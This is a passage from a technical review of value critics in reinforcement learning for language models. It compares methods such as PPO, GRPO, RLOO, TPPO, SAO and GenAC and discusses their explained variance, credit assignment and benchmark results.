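This critic explains 81% of the variance in rewards, but it gives every possible next step the same value, so using it to choose the best of five steps is no better than picking at random, which is right 20% of the time.

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured explained variance against sampled values rather than single rewards, which makes the example stronger. Before the answer begins, the true value is 0.05 or 0.95, and the critic explains all of the variance. By the end, the true value equals the reward, and the critic explains 81% of the variance. At points in between, it explains between 81% and 100%. A critic could therefore score 0.7 to 0.9 after learning little more than which problems are hard.

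The benchmark looks so different because Chen and colleagues removed problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, which raise a prompt-only critic's explained variance. If the remaining success rates were spread evenly between 10% and 80%, a perfect prompt-only critic would explain only 16% of the variance in rewards. Explained variance is therefore not comparable across different sets of problems.

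Explained variance can still be useful for following one critic over time. *Unlocking the Critic* tested nine checkpoints of a critic on the same attempts. It measured how often each checkpoint ranked a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same problem, so a checkpoint could not score better by recognising hard problems. Across the checkpoints, this measure had a correlation of 0.98 with explained variance. However, the test compared whole attempts, which is easier than choosing between next steps.

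Explained variance is also a reasonable measure of how useful a critic is as a baseline, which doesn't need to rank steps. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts training compared with using the batch's average reward as the baseline. A critic with negative explained variance would normally be a noisier baseline than a constant.

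### Later measurements inside single answers

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, from September 2026, separates the ability to tell answers apart from the ability to follow changes within an answer. Let v be the critic's prediction, q the true value, and v̄ and q̄ their averages over one answer. The average squared error within that answer is then

mean (v − q)² = (v̄ − q̄)² + mean [(v − v̄) − (q − q̄)]²

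The first term is the error in the answer's average value, and the second is the error in how the value changes over the course of the answer. If a critic predicts the correct average at every point in an answer, the first term is zero, but the critic misses every rise and fall in value.

The test used a critic for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 points in 64 answers. The sampled values often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions hardly changed and sometimes moved the wrong way. During training, the critic became better at distinguishing successful answers from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer. Because this comparison mixed answers to different problems, some of the improvement may have come from recognising which problems were easy.

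The same flattening appeared in FrozenLake, a simple maze game where the true value of every square is known. With the same training setup, larger mazes made the critic's predictions smoother and less accurate, so the problem isn't specific to language.

The paper's three-state remedy reduced the squared error by 36% when measured 30% of the way through an answer, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. The policy's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

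*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the critic correctly predicts if the value rises or falls between points in an answer. It used 64 training problems with eight answers each, and estimated the value at nine points in every answer by sampling 128 continuations from each point. PPO's critic for Qwen3-8B-Base got the direction right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, which is slightly worse than guessing. In one answer, after the model incorrectly wrote that an equation had only one solution, the sampled value fell by 0.99 while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

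Their remedy starts from how a true value changes when the model adds a token. For rewards of 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds V(s_{t+1}) − log-odds V(s_t) = log [ P(a_t | s_t, success) / P(a_t | s_t, failure) ]

The log-odds of a value V are log(V/(1 − V)). In the first divisibility example, the model's remark about the overlap raised the value from 0.30 to 0.90. This multiplied the odds by 21, from 3/7 to 9, so the remark must be 21 times as likely in a successful attempt as in a failed one.

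A standard critic predicts each value separately. Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) instead has the critic output a change in log-odds at each token, adds up the changes so far and converts the total to a probability. The critic still trains only on the final outcome.

With a fixed policy, this raised accuracy on the direction of changes from 50.7% to 52.7%. When Wang and colleagues counted only changes that were distinguishable from sampling noise, the accuracies were still only 51.1% and 53.9%, so noise isn't the main reason they are low.

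The trained policies improved much more than one would expect from these figures, from 34.6% to 41.6% with 4 billion parameters and from 37.5% to 45.9% with 8 billion. This may be partly because TPPO keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. A standard critic can predict values above 1, which at λ = 1 makes the advantage of a successful answer negative, at least before normalisation. Using a standard critic limited to predictions between 0 and 1 improved on PPO, but by less than TPPO did.

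TPPO's lead over PPO may be smaller with a better-tuned PPO baseline. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* reports that ordinary PPO reached 48.5% with the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same seven benchmarks, above TPPO's 45.9%. The training problems were different, so this doesn't show that TPPO is ineffective.

### Large differences are easier to rank

A critic that is close to chance on average can still be useful if it gets the important choices right. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tested this with language-model agents, which act in an environment over many steps. At each step, the policy proposed four actions. The researchers tried each one in a copy of the environment and had the critic value the result.

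The critic's ranking of two actions matched the results of further attempts in 57% of 195 pairs, which is only about two standard errors above chance. Accuracy was 71% for the quarter of pairs where the critic's predictions differed most. In 12 pairs, one action led to success in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ranked 11 of these correctly.

Choosing the action with the highest predicted value raised the success rate to 70.4%, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote among the four proposals and 54.4% for a single proposal. The policy didn't change, so the whole gain came from the critic's choices. The critic's task was easier than judging the next phrase of a proof, because the critic could use the environment's actual response to each action.

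Averaging several predictions can also reduce error. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) found that the critic's prediction for a partial answer had a mean absolute error of 0.211. Having the policy continue the answer several times and averaging the critic's predictions 10,000 tokens later reduced the error to 0.065. Some of this improvement came from actual rewards, which replaced the critic's prediction for any continuation that had finished by then.

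These critics all output a number directly, whereas *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tests critics that reason in words first.

### When better predictions don't improve the policy

Wei and colleagues compared an ordinary critic for mathematics with one that also received information hidden from the policy. Near the start of an answer, the two critics were almost equally accurate. At the last token, the ordinary critic explained 53% of the variance in rewards, while the better-informed critic explained 97%. The answer is complete by then, so the ordinary critic had trouble judging whether it was correct, not predicting what the policy would write next.

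Yet the trained policies were almost equally accurate, differing by at most 0.9 points at every batch size from 16 to 4,096 answers and by at most 0.3 points on average over five benchmarks.

The likely reason is that the training methods used the predictions differently. Wei and colleagues used the length-dependent λ with S3AC's large constant (α = 1.5), so the critic acted mainly as a baseline. In VinePPO, the actual reward of the training answer is used only at the last step, so the accuracy of the predictions matters much more.

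## Why does training without a critic work so well?

If a critic serves mainly as a baseline, a simpler prediction may work as well. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, uses the average reward of a group of answers as its baseline. By mid-2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* described methods without a critic as the default for language models.

### Eight answers to one prompt

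Let r_i be the reward of answer i in a group of G answers, r̄ the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. GRPO calculates the advantage as

Â_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer with the average of the others:

Â_i = r_i − (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j

Suppose the model attempts the divisibility problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The table also includes Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

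| Method | Prediction for a correct answer | Prediction for a wrong answer | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.25 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | 0.14 | 0.29 | +0.86 | −0.29 |

These advantages are still reward prediction errors, although GRPO rescales them. The group average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value, with a standard error of about 0.15 here. Because this average includes the answer's own reward, Dr. GRPO's average update is 7/8 the size of the true gradient, but it points in the same direction. RLOO's advantages are exactly 8/7 of Dr. GRPO's, which removes this shrinkage.

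Dividing by σ has a larger effect, because it gives more weight to groups with lopsided results. In a group of eight answers, a single correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of four correct answers gets 1. Without the division, these would be 0.875 and 0.5. If rewards are continuous, a group whose scores differ only in the third decimal place can get advantages as large as those in a group whose scores differ widely. Wei and colleagues therefore focused on Dr. GRPO in their simulated control tasks.

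Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. *ProCAP* (2026) points out that, for agents, this rewards harmful steps in successful attempts and penalises useful steps in failed ones. In the example, the correct sums in a failed answer get an advantage of −0.58, the same as the mistake that follows them.

Much of this unfairness cancels within the group. If all eight answers begin with the same two sums, those tokens receive a total of 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero before rounding. If three answers then mention the overlap, and one of them fails because of a later mistake, the remark receives a total of 2 × 1.73 − 0.58 ≈ +2.89, while the five answers that skip it receive a total of −2.89. Comparing the answers therefore identifies the decisive step without predicting anything partway through an answer.

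Real answers rarely share exact wording, so the cancellation depends on the policy treating similar passages alike. The original GRPO formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length, which Lian notes favours shorter answers.

### A second model or more answers

PPO usually keeps three models in memory: the policy, a frozen reference copy used to measure how far the policy has drifted, and the critic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO needs only the first two. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reports a similar saving for ReMax, whose baseline is the reward for the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. ReMax used half as much GPU memory as PPO and trained twice as fast. Small critics like those in AsyPPO would narrow this gap.

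GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, but it doesn't necessarily need more answers in total. A batch of 128 answers could contain one answer to each of 128 prompts or eight answers to each of 16, so GRPO may cover a narrower range of prompts. It also has to restart from the same prompt repeatedly, which is easy for a mathematics problem but harder for an agent whose actions change its surroundings.

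If all the answers in a group score alike, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing about the task. This happens often when a problem is very hard or very easy:

| Success rate | All 8 answers score alike | All 16 answers score alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |

DAPO's remedy, dynamic sampling, generates more answers until the batch has enough mixed groups. In Lian's experiments with the Countdown number game, larger groups made training more stable and improved accuracy, but dynamic sampling didn't help. A critic avoids the problem because a failure with a predicted value of 0.05 still gives an error of −0.05. This is a weak signal, though, unless the critic can also tell which steps made failure more likely.

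### Ordinary critics had little to add

The simplest explanation for GRPO's success is that it loses very little by dropping the critic. Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary critic was about as accurate as the group average. At λ = 1, PPO uses its critic only as a baseline, so the two methods should then perform similarly.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a comparison that fits this explanation. DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model (2.4 billion active per token) on competition mathematics. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1. DeepSeek preferred GRPO because it doesn't require tuning λ or using extra memory and compute for a critic.

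This explains why the two methods get similar results, but not why either can learn from one reward spread over thousands of tokens.

### Pretrained models make fewer real choices

A pretrained model is nearly certain of most tokens before it writes them, and these tokens hardly affect the update. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, estimate a token's squared gradient from the model's probabilities:

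ŵ_t = 1 − 2π(y_t) + Σ_v π(v)²

Here y_t is the token the model chose, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. For a token with probability 0.99, ŵ is at most 0.0002. In the earlier example, where the candidates "so", "giving" and "but" had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, ŵ is 0.26 for "so" and 1.26 for "but".

Wei and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no baseline, the variance of an update from one answer grows at most in proportion to the answer's length. The same reasoning gives a tighter limit, the sum of the tokens' average squared gradients. Nearly certain tokens add almost nothing to this sum, so a 5,000-token answer with 200 uncertain choices may be closer to a 200-step problem. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, which is consistent with this.

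This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Wei and colleagues measured gradient noise only in control tasks, where the policies were small networks without pretraining.

### The Value-Gradient Hypothesis

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) argues that training without a critic carries some of the information a critic would provide. The paper studies the value gradient, ∂V/∂h, the direction in which to change the model's internal state h to raise the expected reward.

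The argument starts with an idealised model in which every operation is smooth, including the choice of each token, and the randomness comes from an outside source. For a single answer, the chain rule then gives ∂R/∂h, the gradient of the final reward with respect to any earlier state h. The average of this gradient over the possible continuations is the value gradient ∂V/∂h, so each answer provides a noisy sample of it.

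GRPO uses only the size of the reward, not its slope. But a theorem from 2012 shows that updates based on the size and updates based on the slope are equal on average if the policy chooses a continuous action by adding random noise to a preferred one.

Real tokens are discrete, so no derivative passes through the choice of a token. However, attention gives later positions direct access to the model's internal states at earlier ones, so training can send a gradient back along this route. Asadulaev and colleagues estimate that the missing part is at most

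C √(H_t / log |V|)

where H_t is the entropy (uncertainty) of the next-token probabilities, |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and C is a constant. Pretrained models are usually confident, so they expect this part to be small.

The idealised part of the proof assumes a smooth model and reward, added noise, and inactive clipping, and language models do not satisfy the first two. The definition of the backward signal is also a problem because it uses the last layer's internal states, while later positions in a standard transformer take input only from the earlier layers.

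If h instead means a state that later positions do read, there is a shorter route to the conclusion. Let y be the rest of the answer. The logarithm rule behind the policy gradient gives

E[ R(y) ∇_h log p(y | h) ] = ∇_h Σ_y p(y | h) R(y) = ∇_h V(h)

The expression in the first brackets is the backward signal for one answer, so its average is the value gradient, whether or not the model is smooth or confident. This also holds for REINFORCE, so the hypothesis doesn't explain why GRPO can work without a critic's noise reduction. In any one failed answer, GRPO's signal still discourages the good steps along with the bad.

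Asadulaev and colleagues tested their theory's prediction that reinforcement learning helps most when a model has both a strong value-gradient signal and room to improve. They applied GRPO to 20 pretraining checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt, and the reward was the probability the model gave to the correct label.

The score had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the improvement from training. Adding the starting reward to the score gave a correlation of 0.73 with the final reward, partly because the final reward includes the starting reward. The test included no critic, and its task needs only one token, so it can't show how credit is assigned across the tokens of a long answer.

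### Varying the baseline without a critic

The Optimal Token Baseline lets the advantage change from token to token while still using only a group of answers. Li and colleagues add up ŵ from the start of answer i to token t, call the total W_t^(i), and use it to weight the rewards:

B_t = Σ_i W_t^(i) R^(i) / Σ_i W_t^(i)

Suppose that at token 200 the two correct answers have totals of 30 each and the six wrong ones have 10 each. The baseline is then 60/120 = 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Answers with large gradients contribute the most noise, so the baseline moves towards their rewards, which makes their updates smaller.

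This baseline isn't a prediction of success from the text so far. When rewards are 0 or 1, it always lies between 0 and 1, so no token in a failed answer can get a positive advantage, even if it belongs to a correct step. The baseline can only change how strongly training penalises that step.

It still improved training. Li and colleagues report each method's best score:

| Method | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-7B with Python, AIME 2025 |
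|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.3% | 31.4% | 18.5% |
| RLOO | 24.4% | 29.0% | 20.1% |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 30.3% | 37.3% | 28.1% |

Groups of four answers worked about as well as groups of 32 and required about two-thirds fewer generated tokens. The experiments show that GRPO's baseline can be improved, but they did not include a learned critic, so they don't show whether one would work even better.

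### Which method wins depends on the batch

Comparisons of training with and without a critic have given conflicting results. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, reports that PPO at λ = 1 clearly beat GRPO in the Logic-RL project. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* cites work in which RLOO consistently beat PPO when training from human preferences. More recently, Qi and colleagues used a carefully designed critic and one answer per prompt, and matched or exceeded a group-based method on mathematics in models with up to 30 billion parameters.

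Wei and colleagues offer a way to reconcile such results. They use the cosine similarity between an update and the true gradient, which is 1 if the two point the same way:

average similarity ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of answers in the batch, c is the similarity that remains after averaging out all noise, and ν measures the noise. A critic can reduce ν, but errors in its predictions of future reward also lower c if the policy relies on them. In an invented example, PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 10 answers, the similarity is 0.24 for PPO and 0.10 for GRPO. With 10,000, it is 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO. GRPO has the higher similarity when the batch exceeds 1,500 answers.

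They then ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, using the same policy objective for both methods:

| Task | Where PPO led | Where GRPO caught up |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answers up to 4,096 tokens | 4 and 16 answers per batch, by 1.9–2.7 points | 1,024 and 4,096 answers |
| Command-line agents, up to 65,536 tokens | 128 and 512 attempts per batch, by up to 5.9 points | 2,048 attempts, within 0.6 points |

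PPO's lead in mathematics is for the best of its three versions. At large batches, GRPO beat the version that relied most on its critic and tied with the other two.

Compute use followed the same pattern. For the agents, PPO with 128 attempts per batch matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the GPU time (91 hours against 342). With 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO while using 18–29% less GPU time. The critics were helped by pretraining and by access to information hidden from the policy, such as reference answers or the tests used for grading. Each agent result also comes from a single training run.

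### What laboratories report using

Published training reports show no single standard. DeepSeek used GRPO for R1, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 (2025) with a different objective that also subtracts the average reward.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a further stage in DeepSeek-V4's training that needs neither a critic nor a group baseline. The final model writes text and, at every position, learns to match the next-token probabilities of several specialist models. This stage combines skills the specialists already have, so it doesn't explain how they acquired them.

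Two 2026 reports describe training agents with a critic. Z.ai did this for GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, and Kuaishou did it for its coding agent, KAT-Coder-V2.5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about their algorithms, so we can't tell from these reports which approach is most common among leading developers.

### Long agent tasks

The case for critics is strongest in agent training, where an attempt can involve hundreds of actions and take a long time to run. Many systems now train on each attempt as soon as it finishes, but GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in a group. By then, the policy may have changed several times since the faster attempts finished. The GLM-5.2 method, described in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (SAO; Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses a critic and one attempt per prompt, so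 each attempt can go straight into training.

The critic gets two updates for every policy update, and its attention layers stay frozen because training them was unstable. SAO also skips the text that comes back from tools when it calculates TD errors, linking the end of one action directly to the start of the next. Both methods in this comparison used batches of 128 attempts, the same 30-billion-parameter model family and SAO's stricter clipping rule:

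| Test | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 27.0% | 29.8% |
| AIME 2025, with Python | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME, with Python | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| IMOAnswerBench, with Python | 70.0% | 74.0% |

On software repair, the gain is only about 14 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, but the clipping rule alone prevented this, so the collapse isn't evidence for a critic. A more relevant test replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt. This did reasonably well, but Hou and colleagues report that it remained far behind SAO.

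*Li²SAO* (2026) separately tests a lighter version of SAO without its pretrained critic, which is not public. GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning, while the critic did better on multi-turn agent tasks after starting well behind. The proposed remedy is to train with group averages until the critic is ready.

*FOCUS* (2026) combines a critic with extra sampling. It continues an attempt several times from the points where doing so should most reduce the critic's error, then trains the critic on the results. With the same generation budget per step, it beat GRPO and VinePPO on legal reasoning, deep search and finding relevant code. On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, a 9-billion-parameter model reached 55.4%, 7.2 points above the strongest alternative. Because the method also relies on repeated sampling, these results aren't evidence for using a critic alone.

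Kuaishou uses PPO partly for practical reasons. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), agent software often splits one session into several training samples, for example when it summarises earlier work or passes a task to another agent. These samples share an outcome but begin with different text, which makes it hard to define a fair group for comparison. A critic can also help penalise one bad tool call without penalising the whole session.

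Kuaishou's critic may see later turns and the final reward during training. Wei and colleagues note that a baseline can safely use hidden information if, given the current state, that information is independent of the action being judged. A reference answer can meet this condition, but the final reward generally can't. If the critic copied the final reward, every prediction error would be zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

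Developers can often run more attempts instead of training a critic. Wei and colleagues found that even on tasks with up to 64 turns, GRPO caught up with critic-based training at 2,048 attempts per batch and cost less at that point. Assigning credit to individual turns doesn't always require a critic either. *ProCAP* keeps GRPO's comparison of final outcomes and adds a separate score for each turn, with these scores designed to average zero.

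Some training failures come from faults in the test environment, whether or not training uses a critic. Kuaishou's engineers first blamed the learning algorithm for crashes and slow progress, then found that about 16% of early attempts contained such a fault. Reducing these errors to below 2% made training collapses about ten times rarer.

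## Does a critic predict better if it reasons first?

An ordinary critic reads an unfinished answer in one pass and outputs a number. It can't write down intermediate results and build on them, as the policy can. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Zikang Shan et al., April 2026) introduced Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), in which the critic is a language model that writes a short analysis of the unfinished answer before predicting the reward.

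### The complexity argument

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however hard the problem is. A wider network does more work at each step but takes no more steps. Everything such a network can compute falls into a complexity class called TC⁰. A broader class, P, contains every problem a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Theorists widely believe that some problems in P lie outside TC⁰.

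Shan and colleagues build on a 2024 result by Guhao Feng and Han Zhong, who constructed decision problems in which computing the value is as hard as any problem in P. If a common belief in complexity theory is right, a one-pass critic can't represent those values, however wide it is. A critic that reasons in writing first can avoid this limit, because each token it writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers. With enough written steps, a transformer can solve every problem in P.

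This is a worst-case result. Feng and Zhong designed their problems to be hard, and the proof does not show that ordinary mathematics problems are hard in the same way. The result also concerns the exact value under the best possible policy, whereas a critic in training needs only a decent estimate for the current policy. GenAC's critic also does not have unlimited room to reason, since it writes about 300 tokens per prediction and never more than 1,024. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this gap between theory and practice.

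### Five sizes of critic, ten seeds each

The experiment to test this argument used one frozen policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and critics with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters trained to predict the policy's rewards. It included ten training runs at each size, with different random seeds. The test set contained 14,190 partial answers to 1,024 problems, and the reference value for each partial answer came from 16 continuations of it.

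One-pass critics had about the same error at every size, and their error varied sharply between seeds at each size, even though the researchers tuned the learning rate and training length for each size. Critics that reasoned first all used the same settings, but they had lower error at every size, and their error fell steadily with size and varied less between seeds.

The lack of improvement with size fits the complexity argument, but the variation between seeds doesn't. A limit on what a network can represent applies to every seed, so if some seeds produced much better critics than others, training caused at least part of the problem.

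One possible cause is the oversized early gradients in a one-pass critic's new output layer, which S3AC corrects. Shen and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model, trained using S3AC with one answer per prompt, averaged 80.9%, compared with 70.4% for the better of two methods without a critic. One-pass critics can evidently be useful at large sizes, even if they have theoretical limits.

### What the critic reads and writes

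GenAC splits each answer at full stops and line breaks into segments of about 120 tokens, and the critic makes a prediction at each boundary. The prompt describes the solver as a model with 8 billion parameters, gives its average success rate (0.29 in the published example), and then presents the mathematics problem and the partial answer. It instructs the critic to judge the problem's difficulty, infer the model's ability from its writing, look for progress, errors or confusion, and estimate the chance of success. The critic finishes with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the software divides by 10.

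The coarse scale reduces accuracy only slightly. For a critic that knew the true value, rounding to the nearest tenth would add at most 0.0025 to the squared error. But it hides small changes, such as a rise from 0.61 to 0.64.

The success rate in the prompt is a running average that the software updates as the policy improves. A change in this average gives the critic some indication that its old predictions are out of date. A one-pass critic can learn this only through changes to its parameters.

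Training has three stages:

1. GPT-5 writes analyses of partial answers to 12,800 problems, and the critic learns to imitate them.
2. With the policy frozen, the critic makes its own predictions and receives a reward for accuracy.
3. The policy and the critic train together, as in PPO.

The table shows the mean squared error before and after the first two stages. "Without policy information" means the prompt leaves out the details about the policy.

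| Critic | With policy information | Without policy information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted only | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| After imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| After training on actual rewards | 0.051 | 0.058 |

The untrained Qwen model did worse than a critic that always answers 5, whose squared error can't exceed 0.25. GPT-5 did much better than Qwen but much worse than the trained critic. GPT-5 is better at math than the policy, but it has too little information about the mistakes this policy tends to make. Noise in the reference values accounts for at most 0.016 of the trained critic's squared error of 0.051.

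The first stage was optional. A critic that skipped it reached 0.056, although its analyses started longer and their length fluctuated more.

### Why the critic has no reason to exaggerate

In the second and third stages, the critic is itself a policy, and it learns by REINFORCE. If it predicts v and the answer earns r, its own reward is

1 − (r − v)²

An output with no readable score earns 0. Suppose the answer will succeed with probability p, so that r is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The critic's expected reward is then

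1 − p(1 − v)² − (1 − p)v² = 1 − p + 2pv − v² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − v)²

The middle term, p(1 − p), comes from the randomness of the outcome, and the critic can't change it. The last term is never negative and is zero only when v = p, so the critic's best output is the true probability. On the 0 to 10 scale, the best it can do is round p to the nearest tenth.

For p = 0.3, a prediction of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, a prediction of 0.5 earns 0.75, and a prediction of 0 earns 0.70. Squaring the error is essential. If the reward were 1 − |r − v|, a prediction of 0.3 would earn 0.58 on average and a prediction of 0 would earn 0.70. The critic would then learn to answer 0 whenever failure was more likely than success, and 10 whenever success was more likely.

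The squared error also penalizes inconsistent scores. If a critic's scores for the same text vary randomly around the right average, its expected reward falls by the variance of those scores. This matters for a critic that reasons, because two analyses of the same text can reach different conclusions.

The proof shows which prediction gets the highest reward, but it doesn't show that the critic will find that prediction. The reward also depends only on the final number, so an analysis full of mistakes gets full credit if that number is right.

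### Choosing steps and judging unfamiliar problems

Shan and colleagues next tested whether the critic could pick the best of several possible next segments. They used 32 continuations of each segment to decide which was best.

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Critic that reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

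Reasoning clearly helped, though with eight candidates the critic still picked the wrong one two times out of three. Some of these errors come from sampling noise, because 32 continuations are too few to reliably rank candidates with nearly equal values.

The advantage was larger on problems unlike those in training. The next table gives mean squared errors on problems from the training source (DeepScaleR), two other sets of mathematics problems, and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

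| Problems | Ordinary critic | Critic that reasons | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH500 | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

Both critics had lower errors on AIME than on familiar problems, probably only because the policy nearly always fails there, so a low guess is usually right. The reductions in error from reasoning first are more informative, and suggest that the written analysis relies on patterns that carry over between subjects, as the paper argues. The success rate in the prompt may also have helped, if it matched the new problems, by giving the critic a rough centre for its predictions.

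### A small gain for the policy

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps, with eight answers to each of 128 problems per step. It compared GenAC with GRPO, RLOO and VC-PPO, which pretrains a one-pass critic. The paper later added two more runs of GRPO and VC-PPO, but GenAC has only one run.

| Benchmark | GRPO, first run | VC-PPO, first run | VC-PPO, average of three | GenAC, one run |
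|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.46% | 25.83% | 26.18% | 30.00% |
| AMC 2023 | 69.69% | 70.78% | 71.30% | 74.53% |
| MATH500 | 87.20% | 87.54% | 87.98% | 87.48% |
| AIME 2025 | 22.92% | 21.67% | 21.95% | 21.88% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.92% | 53.50% | 53.86% | 54.16% |
| Minerva Math | 42.12% | 43.02% | 43.82% | 43.34% |
| Average | 50.22% | 50.39% | 50.85% | 51.90% |

GenAC's lead over the first VC-PPO run is 1.5 points, and nearly 90% of it comes from two small tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On AIME 2024, GenAC solves 1.25 more of the 30 problems per attempt at the test. Against the average of the three VC-PPO runs, the lead shrinks to about one point, and GenAC is slightly behind on three of the other four benchmarks.

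Shan and colleagues say GenAC is clearly distinguished from both methods. That seems fair for GRPO, whose three runs averaged 49.96%, but doubtful for VC-PPO, whose best run reached 51.23%. With one run of one method and three of the other, a difference of this size could be luck. The paper reports that GenAC's lead was still growing late in training, so a longer experiment might have shown whether the difference was real.

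The modest gain is less surprising given that GenAC trains at λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline. In one published example, the policy has to find where two curves have parallel tangents. The critic predicts a value of 0.6 after the correct opening and 0.1 after the policy wrongly dismisses a valid solution. If the answer fails, the wrong step has an advantage of −0.6 before normalisation, and so does any earlier correct step with the same predicted value. At λ = 0, the wrong step would get −0.5 and the steps around it would get close to zero. A run with a lower λ would have been a better test of the critic's ability to judge individual steps.

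GenAC needs about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. This estimate assumes that the critic processes each answer once and reuses that work for all its predictions. VinePPO, which samples continuations instead, would need about 4.3 times as much as PPO. By the same arithmetic, making five predictions instead of 33 in a 4,000-token answer would reduce GenAC's computation to about 1.2 times PPO's, but the paper doesn't test how well the policy would then learn.

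The comparison with GRPO gives both methods the same number of answers, but GRPO uses less computation. Larger batches for GRPO could have used the remaining computation, and Wei and colleagues found that the benefit of a critic shrinks as the compute budget grows.

### One model that solves and checks

A year before GenAC, *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLⱽ, a method that trains a single model both to solve problems and to check solutions. RLⱽ reuses the solutions that the model writes during training. The model is given each finished solution, followed by a question about whether it is correct, and learns to answer "Yes" or "No". The probability of "Yes" is the solution's score.

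The model uses this score after training, not to compute advantages. It writes many solutions to a problem and adds up the scores of those that agree on an answer. On MATH500, with 512 solutions per problem, RLⱽ was about 4 points more accurate than a model that voted in the same way but had not been trained to check solutions. It could also match that model's accuracy with as little as 1/32 of the computation.

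Training a model to check solutions can make it worse at solving problems. When Sareen and colleagues combined RLⱽ with GRPO and gave checking more weight, the model's checking accuracy rose from about 50% to 80%, but its solving accuracy fell from about 54% to 35%. With a leave-one-out baseline, checking accuracy improved just as much, and solving accuracy was highest at an intermediate weight.

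RLⱽ's checker sees only finished solutions and answers immediately, without reasoning. A version that instead used a separate output layer for scores, as in an ordinary critic, was worse at both solving and checking. Some of GenAC's improvement may therefore come from letting a language model answer in its usual vocabulary, rather than from reasoning first. GenAC's ablations don't separate the two effects, because they include no critic that receives the same prompt and gives its score immediately.

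### Reasoning or better information?

Several later papers improve the critic without having it reason. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the critic other answers to the same problem, along with the reward each one received. These examples show what a successful answer looks like and where the policy tends to go wrong. The critic then predicts the value immediately, using the language model's existing output layer.

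They tested it on nine points in each of 16 answers by Qwen3-1.7B, with reference values from eight continuations:

| Part of the answer | Squared error, partial answer only | Squared error, with other answers |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
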